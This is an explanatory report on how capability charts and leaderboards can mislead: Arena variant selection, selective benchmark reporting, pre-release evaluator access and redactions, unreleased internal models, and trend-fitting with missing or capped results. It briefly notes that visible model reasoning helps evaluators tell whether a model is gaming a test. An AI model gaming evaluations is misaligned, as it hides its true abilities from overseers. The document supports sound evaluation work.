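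The best score is below $x$ only if all ten scores are. If $F(x)$ is the chance that one score is below $x$, the chance for the best of ten is $F(x)^{10}$. This equals one half when $F(x)$ is about 0.933, which for a normal distribution means $x$ is 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The best score is therefore as likely to be above 1,215 as below it, and its average is also about 1,215, even though every variant's true score is lower.

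Later the developer releases a successor that is exactly as good and tests it once. On average it scores 1,200, so it appears to have lost 15 points. The chance that it scores below the published figure is 10 in 11, or 91%, because each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest. Even a successor that was 15 points better would, on average, only match the old score.

If the developer also picked the successor from ten equal variants, both scores would be about 15 points too high and the comparison would be fair on average. False declines appear when a developer tests fewer variants than last time, and false improvements when it tests more.

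| Equally good variants tested | Average excess, random error of 10 points | Average excess, random error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

Singh and colleagues suggested limiting how many private variants a developer can test at a time, for example to three. By this calculation, that limit would roughly halve the bias from testing ten. They also wanted Arena to publish every private score, which would let readers see how many variants were tested to get the best one.

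An error of 10 points is realistic for a lightly tested model. As an experiment, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. The published ranges were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% ranges.

### The operators' reply and the rules in 2026

Arena replied that the ranges for the two copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, since two scores with errors of 11 points will differ by about 12 on average. But a developer that publishes the better of two scores benefits from that noise, so the reply does not address the concern about selection.

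The operators had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. The study is inconsistent about the gains it simulated, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, the operators objected that these numbers depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed in quality. They argued that picking a variant that is really better is useful, and that bias comes only from picking a lucky score. Their own simulation, which used identical variants and real Arena data, found a much smaller bias of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

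The operators' figure matches the last row of the table if each score has an error of 5 points. At 1,000 votes, the minimum in the 2026 rules, the error would be about 8.5 points, and the bias would be about 19 points for 50 variants and 13 for ten. The operators are right that new votes dilute the bias, because those votes come in after the selection. Once a model has as many new votes as old ones, the bias is about half what it was. Readers are therefore most likely to see a false decline when they compare a new model's score with one in a screenshot or news report from its predecessor's launch, rather than with the predecessor's current score.

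Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. It said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them. It also said open models took part in 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the study. Most of that gap comes from different definitions of "open". The study counts fully open-source models separately from those with only downloadable weights, and its shares for the two groups, 8.9% and 29.7%, add up to 38.6%.

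It is harder to tell whether the policy had been secret. In their reply, the operators pointed to rules published in March 2024 by LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site. Those rules limited the leaderboard to publicly released models. But the operators also promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this explicit.

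Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, and in September 2025 it introduced the "preliminary" label. The label applies to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, whereas the operators had first proposed one only when more than ten variants were tested in parallel. However, the original proposal required 2,000 new votes before the label came off, and the 2026 rules require only "enough". The rules set no fixed limit on the number of variants and still don't require Arena to publish the scores of unreleased ones. The selection that the study criticised is therefore still possible, though readers get some warning of it.

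### How removals weaken comparisons between old and new models

The most direct way to check for a regression on Arena is to have voters compare a model with its predecessor. But the site can retire a model because a newer one in the same series exists. Voters can then no longer compare the two, and the ratings must link them through other models.

Each link in such a chain adds error. With about 1,200 votes between two evenly matched models, ignoring ties, the standard error of the measured difference is roughly 10 points. If an old model connects to a new one only through three others, the chain has four links, and the error in the final comparison is $10 \times \sqrt{4} = 20$ points. Many separate chains between the same two models would reduce the error, so removing models does the most harm when few other chains remain. If no chain connects two groups of models, the votes can't be used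 to compare them, just as Epoch AI's method can't compare models whose benchmarks have nothing in common.

Singh and colleagues illustrated the problem by simulating 2,000 battles among seven models with known strengths. The ranking method recovered the correct order when most pairs could meet, but put the four weakest models in the wrong order when the pairings were restricted. They did not show that Arena's real comparisons had become this sparse.

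A change in the mix of prompts can make ratings misleading even when there are plenty of votes. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model retired in 2023 received hardly any votes on Russian prompts. Suppose such a model was level with a rival when most prompts were in English, and the rival is unusually good at Russian. A new model identical to the retired one would now lose to the rival more often than it wins, so the chart would show it rated below the retired model. If the rival were unusually bad at Russian, the chart would show the new model rated higher.

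A second simulation in the study produced this kind of distortion. Four models competed while the mix of tasks gradually shifted, and retiring one of them halfway through changed how the other three ranked at the end.

### The benchmarks developers put in their announcements

Developers have much more freedom in their own announcements, where they choose the benchmarks as well as the model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. It found 231 benchmarks, but developers highlighted none for 27 of the 139 releases.

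Few benchmarks recur often enough to track a developer's progress. Of the 231 benchmarks, 38.5% appeared in just one release and only about a fifth in more than five. Comparing developers is even harder because 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements. The most common benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, the tenth most common in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16%. Developers also helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

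The study covers press releases and company blogs, but not the longer technical documents that often come with a model. A score missing from the announcement may be in one of those documents.

A missing score is more suspicious in a developer's announcement than on an independent evaluator's chart, especially if the developer reported the same benchmark for its previous model. A developer can run almost any public benchmark before announcing a model, so it may well know the score it leaves out, and it has a commercial reason to prefer flattering scores. When METR, an independent evaluator, has no result for a model, it usually doesn't know the score.

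A missing score can be stronger evidence of a decline when the developer regularly reports that benchmark. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of a new model's benchmark scores are lower than its predecessor's. For a benchmark it regularly reports, the developer publishes 90% of the scores that held up and 40% of those that fell. Out of 1,000 scores, 90 that held up and 60 that fell would be missing, so 40% of the missing scores would be declines. For a benchmark it rarely mentions, the developer might publish 20% of the scores that held up and 15% of those that fell. About 11% of the missing scores would then be declines, barely more than the original 10%. Even a real decline on one benchmark would not show that the whole model had regressed.

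Developers sometimes have a good reason to drop a benchmark they usually report. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026, *Why machines will still not rule the world*). The absence of that score from a later OpenAI announcement therefore reveals little about the new model.

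*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for selective reporting and found no significant effect, but it compared whole benchmarks rather than successive models. The test could easily miss a developer that published a good result for one model and left out a worse result for the next model.

Missing scores would be more informative if developers named their tests in advance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends something similar for chemical and biological risks, asking developers to state publicly beforehand what evidence would indicate a substantial increase in a model's risk, though they could still revise their interpretation later. If a developer announced its general benchmarks in advance, it would have to explain any score it left out.

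## Tests before release that depend on a developer's permission

Once a model is on sale, an evaluator can usually pay to test it without asking anyone. Before then, the evaluator needs the developer's permission. The developer therefore has a say in which models an evaluator tests, which snapshot it gets, how long it has for testing and what it may publish.

### What the developer has to provide

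METR's tests of Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 show how much the terms vary. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 with API access and a little extra information from Anthropic. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR judged from its other evidence that the model was roughly on trend, but the test produced no time horizon to plot.

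METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from its developer, Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible, which makes it easier to tell whether a model is gaming a test. In an evaluation like this, the evaluator reaches its own conclusions, but much of the data comes from the developer.

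Tests of dangerous abilities usually need the safeguards turned off as well. Otherwise the model may refuse a task it could have completed, and the refusal looks like a lack of ability.

METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. It does not list xAI, although it has measured Grok 4. If xAI has no such arrangement, METR would have to wait for xAI's models to go on sale before testing them.

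The closest access so far has been at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic kept the right to require that some sensitive findings be redacted.

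Outsiders often can't find out whether such a test is under way. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers on that evaluation see its answers. METR also warns its staff against confirming that they don't have access to something. If METR denied having two of three rumoured models and declined to comment on the third, outsiders would guess that it had the third. So METR's silence about a model isn't evidence that METR hasn't tested it.

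### One snapshot under several names

The resulting record can be confusing, as it is for Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) evaluated the model under an unpaid agreement, using API access and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The observations date from 23 September, but METR published them 47 days later, on 9 November.

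METR believed that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

METR had published a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic four days before that summary, covering the same snapshot under the name "Model 3 Early". METR's summary also appears in Anthropic's system card, the long technical document that accompanies a release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it as section 2.3.6. Anthropic released the model under two product names. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable.

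| Document | Name of the model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Model 3 Early | Published 5 November |
| METR's pre-deployment summary, also in the system card | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Written 23 September, published 9 November |
| Anthropic's release announcement | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Published 9 November |

METR had tested Anthropic's next model, but the assessment listed it under a different label. Someone who searched for "Mythos 5.2" on 6 November would have missed it unless they already knew that label, and would probably have concluded that METR had not tested the model.

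After 9 November it became easier to make the opposite mistake and count one model several times. A careless database could have separate rows for Model 3 Early, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. Suppose an evaluator has tested four of a developer's eight models, which is 50% coverage. If the database lists one of the tested models three times, it will show six tested models out of ten, or 60%. That model would also get three times its proper weight in a trend line.

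Merging the rows has its own risks. Fable's safeguards could lower its score on a cybersecurity test, so readers can't assume that a result for Mythos applies to Fable. The word "Early" also suggests that METR may have tested a different version from the one customers got.

METR's chart uses release dates, so plotting Mythos 5.2 at 23 September would place it 47 days too early. On a trend that doubles every 131 days, a model exactly on the line would then appear 28% above it. Publication dates can also mislead, because the summary of 9 November contains an older judgement than the assessment of 5 November. METR refers readers to that assessment for its broader understanding, which draws on much more internal information.

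METR's results can appear weeks after its tests. It tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, but did not add the model to its chart until 8 May. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% range from 8.5 to 55 hours.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

The broader assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

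Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and whether the findings depended significantly on it. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. According to Anthropic, the redacted details were confidential and could have helped rival developers move faster.

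METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, which a blank space on a chart wouldn't show. But they can't check METR's reasoning. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same documents might have reached a different figure.

The benchmark evidence METR published leaves considerable room for disagreement about acceleration. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions suggests that it mostly removed techniques that worked well. If so, the case for acceleration may look weaker from the public evidence than it did to METR.

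METR left out much less from its report on an earlier pilot, which it ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, states that the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

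Anthropic's opportunity to edit the Mythos 5.2 summary is therefore a real difference in the terms METR worked under, although METR approved the result and there is no sign that the edits changed its conclusions. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic while working under the company's redaction rights. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

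### Results on the UK AI Security Institute's networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks without human help. It has used several networks of different difficulty, each with results for only a few models.

The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later snapshot did better and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

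Zero Energy is a newer and harder company network that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, gives results for three models, all from OpenAI.

| Network | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier snapshot | 3 of 10 |
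| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later snapshot | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later snapshot | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5, Claude Mythos Preview, 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | No published run |

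AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, and it failed every time. If it had 12 attempts, like the other two models, a model with a true success rate of 22% would fail all 12 about 5% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was far behind its successors, though it doesn't prove that the model could never succeed. Claude Mythos 5.2 also has no recorded success on Zero Energy, but there is no published evidence of whether it can succeed, so entering a zero for it would be a mistake.

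AISI had worked with at least one of the missing Claude models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its account of AISI's earlier cyber tests. A model that has been tested on something may therefore still have no result on the network a reader cares about.

The table could also suggest a regression at OpenAI. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, while its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never completed Zero Energy. But these are different networks, and AISI built the second to be harder. No model in the table has a result on both company networks, so the figures can't show how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with GPT-5.5. (On Epoch AI's general index, it scored slightly higher.)

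GPT-5.5 was one of the models missing from METR's chart in August, but it achieved a near-record result in another evaluator's tests. It was the second model to succeed on The Last Ones, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found its cyberattack capability similar to that of Mythos Preview.

The difference in scores between the two snapshots of Mythos Preview is weak evidence that the later one had improved. Together they succeeded in nine of 20 attempts, split three and six. If the snapshots were identical, chance would divide nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The later snapshot's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement.

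The results for GPT-6 Astra are missing its twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting that run as a failure would unfairly lower the success rate from 100% to 92%, since the fault probably has little to do with ability. Slow models are more exposed to such faults, however. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, compared with 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

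The test conditions also limit how far these results apply to the models that customers use. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, using a version that predated the public release. It switched off the cyber safeguards on all three models, and the network had no active defenders. A setup error gave the models extra starting access, so their success rates may be somewhat too high.

### Models that stay inside the company

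Charts of public models can fall behind the most capable models even when evaluators test every release. METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models. METR's chart plots models by release date, so a model that its developer never releases can't appear on it, however capable it is.

In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks but had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to sell.

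The gap appears to have widened since. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

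The sources gave no scores, so their account can't show how many months separate the internal and public models. But there is public evidence of what some of the internal models can do. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

A steady delay between testing and release would shift the public trend later without changing its slope. A growing delay would also make progress look slower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the time horizon of a company's best internal model doubles every four months, and that the delay before release grows from one month to four over a year. The public chart would then show only nine months of progress over those 12 months, and its doubling time would be 5.3 months instead of four.

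Longer delays are plausible. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

### Confidentiality or a public list

Developers have understandable reasons for keeping some of this secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as how the company trains its models and how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to show evaluators far more than it shows the public and let them report their conclusions. An evaluator that couldn't keep secrets would probably get less access, and the public would then lose the conclusions too.

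Publishing more could also discourage developers from looking for problems. METR acknowledges that risk in its proposal for greater openness, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. METR suggests different levels of disclosure, with some information going only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

But much of the confusion described above comes from not knowing what an evaluator tested, and a list could fix that without revealing any scores. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years. If AISI listed those systems and the tests it ran on each, readers could tell whether a model failed a test, took it but had no result published, or was never tested.

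Each entry would need to list the snapshot, any codename, the product name, the dates of testing and release, and the status of the result. METR already provides most of this for Mythos 5.2, including the link to "Model 3 Early", but a reader has to assemble it from several documents.

The case for secrecy is much weaker once a model is on sale, because its existence is no longer confidential. Evaluators could add each model to the list on its release date, even if they can't publish the results. Some developers might object that readers would see a missing score as a sign of trouble. It would help to put a short reason beside the entry, such as "still under review" or "measurement unreliable", as long as the agreement allowed the evaluator to give the real reason.

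A list that included models only after their release would still omit models like Anthropic's Model 2. An evaluator could publish a yearly count of the unreleased models it had tested, without naming them, but when only a few companies grant access, even a count might reveal something about them. METR's suggestion of limited disclosure seems more practical for these models. A government body could hold the full list and say whether the public charts were missing anything important, without identifying the models.

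## How selective testing changes a trend line and how to check for it

A model may be missing from a chart because its developer did not permit testing. Evaluators' budgets, their publishing rules and the difficulty of their tasks also keep models off, and each tends to exclude different ones.

| Case | Who chooses the models | Usual reason for a gap | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's chart in mid-2026 | METR, partly by relevance to risk | Limited capacity, or an estimate METR won't stand behind | The record looks flat during the pause in updates |
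| METR's January 2026 remeasurement | METR, from models it had already scored | The model was withdrawn, needed a different scaffold or was far below the record | Record-setters are over-represented (11 of 14 models, compared with 17 of 33 before), but this hardly affects the doubling time |
| Epoch AI's index | Epoch AI, other leaderboards and developers | Too few usable scores | Either direction, especially for specialised models |
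| METR's hardest tasks | METR, after seeing the results | The model is too strong for the tasks | Growth looks too slow |
| Chatbot Arena | Developers, from their private variants | Low scores stay private | Launch scores are too high, so the next model may seem worse |
| Tests before release | Developer and evaluator together | No permission, confidentiality or no release | Public charts lag behind the best internal models |

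How much any of these errors moves a trend line depends mainly on where the gap falls in the series and what the evaluator plots in its place.

### A trend line from five models

Suppose that record-holding models appear at months 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, with time horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. Let $x$ be the month and $y$ the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in hours, so that $y$ runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and each step of one is a doubling. The average month, $\bar{x}$, is 8. Least squares picks the line with the smallest total squared error, and its slope is

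$$b = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})\,y_i}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2} = \frac{(-8)(0) + (-4)(1) + (0)(2) + (4)(3) + (8)(4)}{64 + 16 + 0 + 16 + 64} = \frac{40}{160} = 0.25$$

That is a quarter of a doubling per month, or a doubling time of 4 months.

The numbers multiplying the $y$ values (−8, −4, 0, 4 and 8) measure how strongly each model's value affects the slope. An error in the first or last model's value therefore changes the slope the most, while the same error in the middle model's value doesn't change it at all.

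| What the evaluator records | Horizons in hours | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All five record-holders | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 months |
| Nothing at month 8 | 1, 2, –, 8, 16 | 4 months |
| Nothing at month 16 | 1, 2, 4, 8, – | 4 months, but the record looks flat after month 12 |
| A ceiling of 8 hours | 1, 2, 4, 8, 8 | 5 months |
| Only a weaker model at month 16 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 4 | 6.7 months |
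| Weaker models at months 0 and 4 | 0.5, 1, 4, 8, 16 | 3.1 months |

When the last model is missing, the fitted line is still right, because the results of the four remaining models double every 4 months. But progress will seem to have slowed to someone who looks at the record instead of the line, because by month 20 the 8-hour record will have stood for eight months, twice as long as any before it.

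A ceiling is worse than a gap because it puts a wrong number at the end of the line, where a point affects the slope most. If the next model, at month 20, also scored 8 hours, the doubling time would rise to 6.4 months. The evaluator can avoid this by recording the result as "at least 8 hours" and using a fitting method that accepts any value of 8 hours or more. The line through the first four models predicts 16 hours at month 16, which is consistent with "at least 8 hours", so the doubling time stays at 4 months.

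The weaker 4-hour model makes the chart look as if AI has got worse, even if that model is a big improvement on its predecessor. An evaluator could end up with this chart if the company behind the 16-hour model refused access.

The last row could come from an evaluator that starts with whatever models it can get and gains access to the leading ones later. Its chart overstates the rate of progress because part of the rise comes from better access.

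Fitting a trend only to record-holders protects it better against weak models at the end of a series than at the beginning. It would discard the 4-hour model, which would bring the doubling time back to 4 months. But it would keep the weak early models, because the first model on any chart is a record by default and the 1-hour model at month 4 beats it.

A steady bias does less harm. If the evaluator always tested models half as capable as the best, it would record 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The doubling time would still be 4 months, but the whole line would be 4 months late.

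### Why a few points can't settle the shape of the curve

Many curves other than an exponential pass close to horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. Measured horizons also have errors, typically a factor of about two in each direction on METR's chart, so these five points don't clearly show that growth is exponential.

A curve whose growth speeds up gives 1.15, 1.9, 3.5, 7.5 and 18.4 hours. A curve whose growth slows down gives 0.87, 2.1, 4.6, 8.6 and 13.9 hours. Both stay within 15% of every point. Extended to month 32, the exponential curve reaches 256 hours and the accelerating one about 2,700, while the slowing one never passes 26.

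Missing models make it harder to tell whether progress is accelerating. The middle model had no effect on the slope, but it affects how far the fitted curve bends as much as the first or last model does. A chart without it can give the right doubling time and still be a poor guide to acceleration. A test ceiling is more directly misleading, because a series that ends 8, 8 looks like growth levelling off.

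The same difficulty arises with METR's real data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compared an exponential curve, two curves that can rise faster, and one that levels off. All four predicted held-out results about equally well. The forecasts below are averages for 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years of work. Some forecasters treat the longer horizon as a sign that AI could automate coding.

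| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The analysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The data barely changed the starting assumption about that date, so they contained almost no information about when it would be.

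A METR employee replied that the scores go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the longer history badly. With the older scores added, the four shapes still fit about equally well. But the longer series has a kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve follows well, which raises the question of whether one curve should cover the whole period. The forecast ranges are also too narrow, because the analysis treated the human task times as exact.

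A doubling time is a much more modest claim than a forecast for 2032. With an exponential curve, the analysis estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range from 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's own estimate. Readers can reasonably use that figure to describe the period it covers without accepting any of the four forecasts.

### What the November 2026 check varied

The check of METR's trend that ErnestScribbler posted on 29 November 2026 seems reassuring because the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, and their error ranges widened by 14%.

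The five-model example shows how both can be true. Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 gives 2.3, 4.6, 9.2, 18.4 and 36.8 hours, which still double every 4 months. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

But the check varied the human completion times for the tasks and kept METR's choice of models, so it can't show how the trend line would have changed if METR had tested the models it skipped. Omitting a model affects the chart at one date, so it can tilt the line in a way that an error shared by all the models can't.

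Errors in human times could also change the slope of the trend line if they depended on task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's harder tasks had attracted stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and asked METR for the data. Writing for METR, a main author of its original paper passed on a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a consistent error in the estimated times could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025, because most of the longest tasks have no measured human times.

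If the long tasks in the example take people only two thirds as long as the evaluator thinks, the last two horizons should be 5.3 and 10.7 hours, and the doubling time becomes 4.9 months. The METR author argues that this kind of error would matter less over the full history, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000.

### Points that don't share a setup

A trend line also needs scores that are comparable across models. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, shows how badly this can go wrong. The games come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

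ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark's operator tests models in two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other setup, the "provider adapter", preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
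|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the adapter. Mowshowitz (2026) covers Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A chart of each model's best score would put OpenAI 21 points ahead of Anthropic, but Fable 5.2 leads by almost nine points on the standard setup.

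Mixing setups can also make an improvement look like a regression. A chart that plotted GPT-6 Astra's adapter score of 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score of 70.3% would show a fall of nearly 30 points, although the newer model gained 7.6 points in the standard setup. The adapter scores can't show a gain that large because GPT-6 Astra was already within 0.1 points of the maximum.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score to the software around it. This is only partly fair. The adapter doesn't change the model, so the extra 37 points still reflect what the model can do when it has access to its own earlier reasoning. A customer whose product preserves that reasoning may care more about the adapter score, but a trend line should use the same setup throughout.

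Even within one setup, GPT-6 Astra's standard score ranged from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, its scores at medium and maximum effort were similar, and its best score came at "high" effort.

Outside developers have also built their own software for the benchmark. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without the system and 95.35% with it. The system reran games that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, so a little of the gain may be luck. In ARC Prize's tests on games it keeps semi-private, the score rose from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. A chart that placed Sol's 95.35% beside Astra's 62.7% would suggest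 instead that OpenAI's models had become much worse within two months.

METR found smaller effects when it moved its tests to new software. On the same older tasks, o3 went from 94 minutes with the old software to 78 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 to 164. Sonnet 4.5's result therefore rose from 1.3 times o3's to 2.1 times, though neither model had changed. Only o3's drop was statistically significant, so chance may explain much of Sonnet 4.5's gain.

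### A procedure for reading a chart

A reader who suspects that a new model is worse than the last, or that progress has slowed, can check in this order.

1. Read the update log before the chart. METR's log shows when it added each model, whereas the chart shows only when the developer released it. The log also records changes to old results, such as the correction of 3 March 2026. Counting its entries is not a way to count models, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appears twice, once for each set of tasks. Other evaluators revise results as well: Constantin reports that ARC Prize changed five metrics after publishing its results for GPT-6 Astra.

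2. Find the model's own predecessor. The point just before it on the chart often belongs to another company, and the record almost always tests a different question. A predecessor should also be the same kind of product. Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper and faster than Fable 5.1, according to Mowshowitz, so even an equal score would be an advance for anyone paying the bill.

3. Keep the models and the setup fixed. METR's page offers estimates from both its older and newer task sets, and a line that takes some points from each may show the change of tasks as progress. If two versions of a trend contain different models, the reader should refit both with only the models they share. Kinniment and colleagues describe their methods and robustness checks in METR's November update, and readers should look at those before adding its figures to the older chart.

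4. Mark the releases that have no result. A list of the developer's releases, with an empty circle on the chart at the date of each untested one, is enough. The circles show whether the gaps are scattered or bunched at the end, where they can do the most damage.

5. Refit the line with plausible values in the gaps, including some pessimistic ones. If the gaps probably share a cause, such as a ceiling, their values should all be high together. Trying random values for each would let the errors cancel and make the trend look safer than it is.

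6. Look for another evaluator's result, and check that it really is separate. Epoch AI's page of time horizons, for example, only repeats METR's figures. The other test should also cover similar work. The METR author notes that time horizons on tasks that require seeing and operating a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

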